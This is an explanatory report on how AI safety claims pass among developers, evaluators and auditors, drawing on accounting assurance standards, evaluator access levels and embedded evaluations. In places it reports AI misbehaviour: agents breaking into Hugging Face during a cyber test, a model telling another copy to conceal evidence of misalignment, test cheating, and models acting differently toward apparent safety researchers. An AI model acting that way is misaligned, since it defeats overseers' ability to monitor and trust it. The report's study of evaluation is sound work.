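# AI developers, evaluators and auditors: how safety claims pass between them and where accountability is lost

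## The three roles and the handoffs between them

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish statements about how safe those systems are. A company may say that a new model gives a novice no real help with a biological weapon, or that staff followed the company's own safety rules before release. Outsiders can rarely check such statements, because the company keeps the model, the test logs and its internal discussions in-house. In response, the work of making and checking these statements has been divided among developers, evaluators and auditors.

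A *claim* is a statement about a system or practice that evidence could show to be true or false. The *developer* builds the system and makes the claim. The *evaluator* measures the system by testing it or assessing its risks, and reports the results. The *auditor*, an independent party, verifies the claim and the measurements behind it by checking them against stated *criteria*, then gives an opinion that other people can rely on. *Assurance* is the degree of confidence that the opinion gives its readers.

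Suppose a developer announces that its new model falls below the danger threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework, the company's published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do about them. An evaluator gives the model forty hacking exercises and reports that it solved nine. The developer's claim could be false even if that count is accurate, so an auditor would ask whether the exercises were relevant to the threshold, whether the evaluator tested the same model that the company released, whether anyone left out unfavorable runs, and whether solving nine of forty shows that the model is below the threshold.

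Usage in the field is looser than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as including both evaluation and verification, so an auditor may well run its own tests. An audit also requires a qualified party to examine the evidence in order to assure others that a claim is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

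### Five roles from the accounting profession

Accountants have long had rules about who may do what to a claim. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's report on its own sustainability practices. It distinguishes five roles, and each has a counterpart in AI:

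- The **responsible party** answers for the thing under examination. In AI this is the developer, which answers for the model and for the practices around it.
- The **measurer or evaluator** applies the criteria to that thing and produces a result. This may be the developer's own test team or an outside evaluator.
- The **engaging party** agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner. It may be the developer, a regulator or a large customer.
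- The **practitioner** gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion. This is the auditor.
- The **intended users** make decisions on the strength of the result. For AI they include governments, customers, insurers and the developer's own board.

One organisation may hold several of these roles, but the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party may be an intended user of the report, but not the only one, because the exercise is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

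The type of engagement determines whether the practitioner may also be the measurer. In an *attestation engagement*, another party does the measuring and the practitioner checks the outcome for material misstatement. In a *direct engagement*, the practitioner both measures and concludes. A misstatement is any difference, deliberate or accidental, between the reported result and what a proper measurement against the criteria would have given. Omissions count as misstatements. In the hacking example, a developer could misstate the result by reporting the nine solved exercises but omitting a later run in which the model solved twenty with better tools, even if every reported number was correct.

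The practitioner also chooses a level of assurance. With *reasonable assurance*, it gives an opinion that the statement is right. With *limited assurance*, it does less work and reports only whether it noticed anything that suggests a material error. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make similar distinctions between AI audits.

### Where the fit is poor

AI developers commonly measure their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

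ISAE 3000 allows one company to be the responsible party, measurer and engaging party at once. IAASB gives the example of a company that writes a sustainability report and hires a practitioner to examine it. But a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, typically appears without a practitioner's opinion, so readers have to rely on the party that built the system, measured it and reported the score.

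Payment is a related difficulty. Under ISAE 3000 a company may hire its own auditor, and accountants accept this because the practitioner is bound by a code of ethics that includes rules on independence, and belongs to a firm with its own system of quality control. AI evaluators share no such code. Brundage and colleagues write that they work mostly under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work under these contracts.

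Sometimes the evaluator and the auditor are the same organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. He wants them to help assess whether models are aligned, which is measurement, and to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is auditing. The accounting standard ISAE 3000 would treat work in which one party both measures and concludes as a direct engagement. That is legitimate, but it leaves no separate party to check the measurement. The developer cannot create that separation by attaching a statement that accepts responsibility for the numbers, because the engagement is still direct if the practitioner did the measuring.

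The criteria are probably the weakest point. Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor can check whether a hiring system's selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance, but not whether the system "is fair". Recognised bodies issue criteria that everyone in finance uses, whereas AI practitioners mostly have to develop their own for each job. Brown gives the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as the benchmark for these audits. Auditors could handle the questions about procedure, but they found hardly any criteria for how the algorithms actually behaved, so each firm had to construct its own.

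For the most advanced models, the threshold often comes from the developer's own safety framework. The developer has then written both the standard and the claim being examined, which makes neutrality hard to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating those the company has picked.

AI systems are also hard to give an audit opinion on. A model's output varies from one run to the next, while a set of accounts stays the same. Brown concedes that there is no settled answer to how many outputs make a sufficient sample, or to what counts as a material error when the result is a probability. Models and the software around them also change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can therefore mislead within days or weeks.

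Brown thinks the accountants' framework is sound and that the field should add AI-specific content to it instead of building another. He has a stake in this view, because his firm, BABL AI, trains algorithm auditors and lobbied for the European approach. Still, the gaps he admits are large. Even perfectly defined roles do little to help a reader if nobody can define "safe enough" in a way that evidence could contradict.

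### Why measuring is not auditing

The clearest statement of the difference between evaluating and auditing comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In 2023, when it was still a team at the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people came to think of it as those companies' auditor. METR said in 2024 that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations.

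METR gave three reasons. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Its results were not formally expected to inform the decision to release. And its access was too limited for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI concluded that judging risky capabilities reliably would require further experiments on the final version.

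More access would have fixed only the last of these defects. With perfect access, METR could have produced an excellent measurement but would still have had no agreed criteria for judging the result and no readers outside the companies to whom it could give an opinion. In the framework that accompanies ISAE 3000, the IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on work other than assurance.

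Some work falls between evaluation and audit. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, in this case from sabotage by the models themselves. The reviewers examined a claim and the reasoning for it, which is much closer to an audit than running tests is. But they said that for many of the facts they had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that their methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review. An auditor working to ISAE 3000 has to stay alert to that possibility.

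Public discussion is still less careful than METR with the terms "auditor" and "evaluator". *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) uses both for the same people while reporting that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. An October 2026 article from News From The States, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, describes a push in California and dozens of countries for mandatory "AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators". This loose usage can mislead readers, who will expect an audit by outsiders to give an independent opinion against a standard, when it may be only a test score that the developer chose to pass on.

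### From the 2023 pilots to evaluators inside the companies

For some time after 2023, outside testing kept roughly the shape of those pilots. In March 2024, *Independent Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes outside evaluators as mostly working through external interfaces before deployment. They often received only the final checkpoint (one saved version of a model) shortly before release, a practice that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a more ambitious plan for periodic assessments, in partnership with developers,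 of the risk of losing control of their systems. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited the incident on 12 September when he called for slower progress in AI capabilities, with embedded evaluators at every leading company as the first step, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said he would welcome outside evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). By 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), linked to similar public calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

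Within weeks, companies were putting this into practice. In November, Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for AI models covertly working against their developers, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. The same month, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. His outline for legislation lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles, so at least one developer now distinguishes embedded evaluation from auditing.

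### Five handoffs

A *handoff* is the point at which a model, result, record or opinion passes from one party to another. A safety claim that completes the whole process passes through five handoffs.

| Handoff | What passes | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access, to the evaluator | A checkpoint, tools, documents, time with staff | Which version, what access and for how long, what the developer withheld |
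| Results, to the public through the developer | The evaluator's findings, whole or in summary | The original report, each redaction and its reason, any disagreement |
| Evidence, to the auditor | The claim, the criteria, test logs and methods | Who tested what and when, and the measurer's written statement about the result |
| Opinion, to its readers | A conclusion with a level of assurance | Scope, criteria, the basis for the conclusion, the date and conditions of validity |
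| Findings, to whoever must act | A specific result that calls for a response | Who received it and when, what they decided, who checked the repair |

At each of these points, the meaning of a claim can change while its wording stays almost the same. In the example of the forty hacking exercises, the evaluator knows that an early checkpoint of the model solved nine of them with a two-hour limit. The developer may write in its summary that outside testing found limited cyber capability. An auditor who receives only the summary and the score can confirm that the two agree and still miss the time limit. A customer who reads the auditor's opinion may take it to cover the product on sale, which is a later version of the model.

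Records protect against this drift, and accountants have a workable test of whether a record is good enough. Under ISAE 3000, an assurance practitioner considers what another practitioner with no previous experience of the engagement would need to understand the work and the main decisions. The firm ordinarily completes the file within 60 days of the report and keeps it for at least five years. Few AI evaluations involve an assurance practitioner, so the standard seldom applies to them, but its test would suit an evaluator's notes just as well.

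### What accountability requires

Even when records are good, nobody may be required to act on them. Accountability exists when outsiders can identify who is responsible for a claim or finding, and that person or organisation must answer for it and faces a consequence if the answer is inadequate. The consequence might be legal liability, a delayed release or an auditor's loss of accreditation.

Each condition can fail without the others. When a developer paraphrases an evaluator's result incorrectly, each can blame the other. ISAE 3000 settles the equivalent question for auditors by making the practitioner solely responsible for its conclusion, even where it relied on an outside expert's work. In the 2023 pilots, everyone knew who had tested the models and who had built them, but no one had agreed to answer for the findings. Consequences are the least developed of the three conditions. One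 contributor to NTIA's inquiry thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make it easier to prove an auditor wrong, but it would also push auditors away from questions of degree, which most judgments about dangerous capabilities depend on.

A sound measurement can most easily be wasted at the last handoff, when a finding passes to whoever must act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on actual decisions. GovAI's researchers want clear mechanisms for escalating a concern, and the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards, though a right to reach the board would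 not oblige it to reply.

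## What the developer gives the evaluator: the model, the access and the time

Before testing starts, the developer decides which version of the model the evaluators may use, what they may do with it, which documents and staff they may consult, and how many days they have. These terms limit what the evaluators can conclude, especially when the results are reassuring. Evaluators who get a model to carry out a cyberattack have shown that it can, even if their access was poor. If they fail, another team with different tools or more time might still succeed.

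An evaluation gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous capability that the model has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that wider access would make these rarer. They also expect fewer false alarms, since evaluators could rerun their tests and would know more about the system. In the public evaluation reports they surveyed, outside evaluators mostly had restricted access to the model, little information they could verify, and days instead of weeks for testing.

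### Which version, with which safeguards

A developer keeps changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testing often starts on an early checkpoint. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Evaluators who test only an early checkpoint cannot say what the released model can do. Later training usually adds ability, so an alarming result is still useful, but a reassuring one may be out of date by the time readers see it. METR (2026) published its summary for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

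Some claims concern models that the public cannot use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, because tests of released products would have missed any unreleased models.

Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are switched on. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers. Either safeguard can hide an ability. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Evaluators need all the safeguards on to judge how well they work. To measure capability, they need a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and a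 way to turn the classifiers off.

The labels for these configurations are ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and goes to vetted users. Later, the same document says Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards" and describes the helpful-only version in nearly the same words. A reader who learns that outsiders tested the model without safeguards therefore can't tell whether it still had its training to refuse.

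### What evaluators may see and change

Most outside evaluators work through an API, a connection over which their software sends prompts and receives answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. It may include the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Without that text, evaluators often cannot tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, misunderstood it or held back. Some developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the passage that would explain the failure.

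Training can make even the raw text less informative. If a developer penalises a model for bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out. METR (2026) credited OpenAI for refraining from such training in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who can only query a model have to take the developer's word for whether it was trained this way.

Without permission to fine-tune a model, evaluators cannot put a reliable upper limit on what it could do if someone retrained it, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The gap between what evaluators can find and what users can get the model to do is widest where customers can fine-tune it themselves. AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators have the same permission in those cases.

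Counting successes is also an unreliable way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. Evaluators who ask a hundred times have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90). With *log-probabilities*, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, they can calculate the chance of a given short answer directly. Charnock and colleagues class access to log-probabilities as grey-box, along with fine-tuning on custom data. Developers have reason to be wary of sharing log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

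White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internal state, meaning its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (how changing each weight would change the output). Evaluators can use these to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off) or for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Both are hard to find by querying the model alone. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, though researchers had used them on models with public weights.

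Outsiders can inspect some models more deeply when the developer takes no part. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". Anyone can download those models and retrain them or study their internals without permission. But the evaluator starts after the release, too late for a bad result to delay it, and has none of the developer's internal documents.

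Tools matter too, because a model that writes code performs much better with a good *scaffold*, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. A weak scaffold can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, as well as the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", and the raw chain of thought.

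### What the developer tells them, and for how long

If a developer runs tests similar to an evaluator's and gets a worse result, the evaluator won't know unless the developer discloses it. The developer can at least make a yes-or-no statement, as OpenAI once did when it attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This helps, but the developer still decides what counts as a contradiction. Full test reports and transcripts would let evaluators look for discarded runs and see whether a low score came from a limit of the model or from a careless test.

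A developer can also give evaluators documents so that they can examine an argument instead of a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. With only the public text, METR could have judged whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the missing passages supported it.

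Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as whether people follow a monitoring rule when a deadline is close. Unless evaluators can interview staff and have some say in whom they interview, they can confirm that a policy exists but not that anyone applies it.

Records of incidents inside the company are just as hard to replace. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in internal use, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, since OpenAI had detected the behaviour through its monitoring and disclosed it. But METR also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might be better behaved or might have learned to evade the monitors. It wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

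How much of this access evaluators can use depends on how long they have. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, a team with three weeks or less can try known prompts and public benchmarks but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. This is a serious problem when the existing tests are too easy for a new model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR could not establish a limit and said it would have to build more hard tasks to do so.

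When testing lasts as long as a month, the developer may change the model considerably in that time, leaving the evaluators with thorough results on a version nobody will use. Letting them repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint solves this, but it takes time just when the developer wants to release.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues group these permissions into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. They wanted to clarify the word "appropriate" in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code recognises three standards that could count as appropriate, and the researchers match one level to each.

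| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations and gradients, fully custom fine-tuning, direct access to classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
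| Time | At least 20 business days | No increase | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The researchers acknowledge that the match is an interpretation. The Code requires access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to their chains of thought, for outside monitoring after release, but it does not list helpful-only versions among the things evaluators must have before release. Charnock and colleagues reason that supplying the same access earlier would cost about as much and pose similar security risks, so the requirement probably extends to testing before release. A developer could dispute that inference. The figure of 20 business days is firmer because the Code itself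 describes it as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation.

The levels make it easier to describe an evaluation, but a single label can mislead. The researchers assign AL1 the same 20 days as AL2, yet write that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests or rerun them. They also say that a developer may give different levels of model access, information and time. If an evaluator had AL2 access to the model for only one week, calling the evaluation "AL2" would hide its main weakness, the lack of time. Reporting the levels of access, information and time separately avoids this.

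The lowest level, AL1, is also more generous than much of current practice. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2, using existing contracts and technical protections to contain the risk of leaks. Just over seven months after they published, METR still had less time than AL1 calls for when it evaluated one of Anthropic's most capable models.

### Ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1

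METR (2026) evaluated how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research and development. It published the evaluation on 1 September, the date of Anthropic's system card for the model. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the company's controls, and an interview with a member of Anthropic's AI R&D Intel team. It also drew on what it had learned about earlier models for its Frontier Risk Report.

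METR's own tests came second. It had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, half the time that the EU Code considers appropriate, and it used a small number of tasks. In one, called Sunlight, a model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a third tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

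METR had good reason to rely on Anthropic's benchmark results. It could not have run 212 benchmarks in ten days, and scores on many benchmarks can reveal a jump in ability that would not show up on a few tasks. A developer that falsified so many figures would also risk exposure once others could run the same tests. But METR did not choose the benchmarks or watch the runs. If Anthropic had used a poor scaffold, or left out a test on which the model did alarmingly well, METR might not have detected the problem with its own few tasks.

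Anthropic's system card rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Because Anthropic supplied most of the evidence METR examined, their agreement is weaker support for the rating than if each had investigated independently. It mainly shows that METR found Anthropic's evidence plausible and that METR's own short tests did not contradict it.

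METR called the work a preliminary assessment. Three weeks later, for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. It said it was collecting evidence about capabilities, not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded arrangements of late 2026 change evaluators' information and time more than their access to the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partnership on 18 September. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work of testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

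On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The METR team had six people, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), lists the terms as company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. At OpenAI, the six people from Apollo Research have four months, roughly eight times as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

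Comparing evaluators' access with the risk team's is more informative than calling it "employee-like", because employees of one company see very different things. An engineer may be able to open the training logs but not the minutes of a release meeting. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Being embedded also does not amount to having AL3 access. Evaluators might read every internal message about a model and still lack permission to fine-tune it or examine its activations. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access does not replace another.

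The case of Mythos 5.2 shows the value of the additional information. METR first evaluated the early snapshot through an API, with some facts from Anthropic. It then assessed the company with much deeper access, and its summary of the API tests now refers readers to that assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for its broader view. Deep access also has drawbacks, including friendships between evaluators and the people they assess, and more confidential evidence that the evaluators cannot publish.

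### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a ranking. The entry that placed second, with a score of 1417, was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version in the small print. LMArena later ranked the downloadable model 32nd.

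Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one, which it had optimised for chat, also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the rules as it expected developers to, and should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and revised its leaderboard policies to stress fair and reproducible evaluation.

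The votes were real and the score was accurate, but the name led people to credit one model with the performance of another. LMArena measures popularity, but the same mistake can happen in a safety test, with worse consequences if evaluators see a more cautious variant than the one customers get. Evaluators with only API access see a name and the answers, so they cannot confirm for themselves which model produced them.

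Sometimes the model changes during a test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. When the model's safeguards flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, and testers could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would experience. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores describe different systems and should not be listed together under one name.

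### Models that respond to who is asking

Even with the right checkpoint and settings, evaluators may not see the behaviour that other users get. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a research organisation that develops ways to examine AI systems, on what they call user awareness. Claude Code includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives. The researchers invented or assembled 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same tasks under each identity, and none of the tasks related to who was asking.

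When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and slightly harsher when grading answers. Those averages are small, but some individuals produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest effects.

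The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and in 16 the fall was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again made up most of the top ten, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th. Because the ranking differed between models, an evaluator could not simply keep a list of names to avoid.

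Reading the visible reasoning would seldom have exposed any of this. In the main experiment, the model's reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (less than 1%), although for Claude Sonnet the researchers could read only summaries. In the wider comparison, such mentions had almost disappeared among the newest GPT and Claude models, but the changes in behaviour remained.

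The study measured stated confidence, grading and the handling of borderline requests, so it does not show that models hide dangerous abilities from safety researchers. Claude also refused well-known AI figures outright about as often as it refused anyone else. But evaluators are the sort of people who produced the strongest effects, and many models also reacted to made-up users with an Anthropic address. An embedded evaluator who works on company hardware under a company account could set off the same reaction. Evaluators can guard against this with little extra work by running part of each test under an ordinary identity and comparing the results.

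### The minimum record

The record of this handoff should start with a version identifier more exact than a product name. The developer could supply its internal name for the checkpoint and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. Evaluators who never hold the weights cannot compute the hash themselves, but an auditor could later compare it with the released model's hash. If the two differ, the developer should write down what it changed between the two versions.

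The second entry is the configuration. It should state separately whether the model had been trained to refuse and which classifiers were running, since "no safeguards" can mean the absence of either. It should also list the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the form in which evaluators saw the model's reasoning, any rule for passing prompts to another model, and the identity under which the evaluators logged in.

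Next is an access log, which records who used the model, on which days and through which interface, which documents they read, and whom they interviewed. Much of this takes no extra work, because Charnock and colleagues already recommend such logs to protect the developer's secrets. For evidence that the evaluators did not produce, such as the 212 scores for Mythos 5.1, the log should record who supplied it and whether the evaluators saw the underlying runs.

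The last entry lists what the evaluators asked for and did not get, with the developer's reason for each refusal. METR's summaries already include what the developer provided, but without a list of refusals, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluators thought a missing test unnecessary or the developer prevented it. Some refusals will have good reasons, such as the risk of leaking a method for defeating the safeguards. They should still be on the list, because an auditor who later receives the file needs to know which conclusions the evaluators could not draw.

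## How the evaluator produces a result, and what it must write down

Evaluators choose tasks, work out how to get the model's best performance, run it, grade its answers, discard some runs, combine the rest into a score and compare that score with a threshold. Two competent teams testing the same model can make different choices at any of these steps. The model that solved nine of forty hacking exercises might have solved five or fifteen under other reasonable choices, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which choices produced it.

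### Choosing the tasks

Most evaluators start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. If the benchmark is too easy, every strong model gets nearly full marks and the score no longer distinguishes them. If the questions and answers have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of skill.

Even carefully maintained benchmarks contain mistakes. METR summarises a model's ability at software work as a *time horizon*. It measures how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is one half. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring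 errors or tasks on which a model could easily cheat. METR removed or changed two fifths of the original tasks in all, so a score means little unless the record gives the version of the task set.

The spread of task difficulty also limits what a score can show. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR treats its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable for this reason, and running the same tasks more often would not make them more reliable. Besides the version, evaluators should write down how many tasks they used, how they picked any subset, and which ability they think the tasks measure.

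### Getting the model's best performance

Evaluators underestimate a model when they do too little elicitation. They can also overestimate it if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report results for, because the prompts then fit those tasks better than others. The July 2026 *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The network links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

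The network's remedy is to split the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators experiment freely on two to five tasks, refine prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and leave the remaining 20 to 30 per cent untouched until the final test. With forty hacking exercises, about ten would remain for the reported result, too few for a precise score. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set matters more. METR instead uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then runs a larger test set.

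The settings include the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary, the amount of reasoning allowed, and the limit on output length. The choice of host also matters when several companies host the model, since some serve versions with reduced precision or a shorter context window. Evaluators should record every configuration they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final one, so that readers can tell how many prompts and settings the team tried.

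### How many tries

Because a model's answers vary, evaluators usually run each task several times. They then have to decide what counts as solving it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% success rate and ten tries, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

An evaluator could truthfully report a success rate of either 10% or 65% for the same model. The lower figure applies to a user who asks once. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a good answer, so it is often more relevant for dangerous capabilities. If a report omits *k*, the number of attempts, readers have to guess which case its figure covers.

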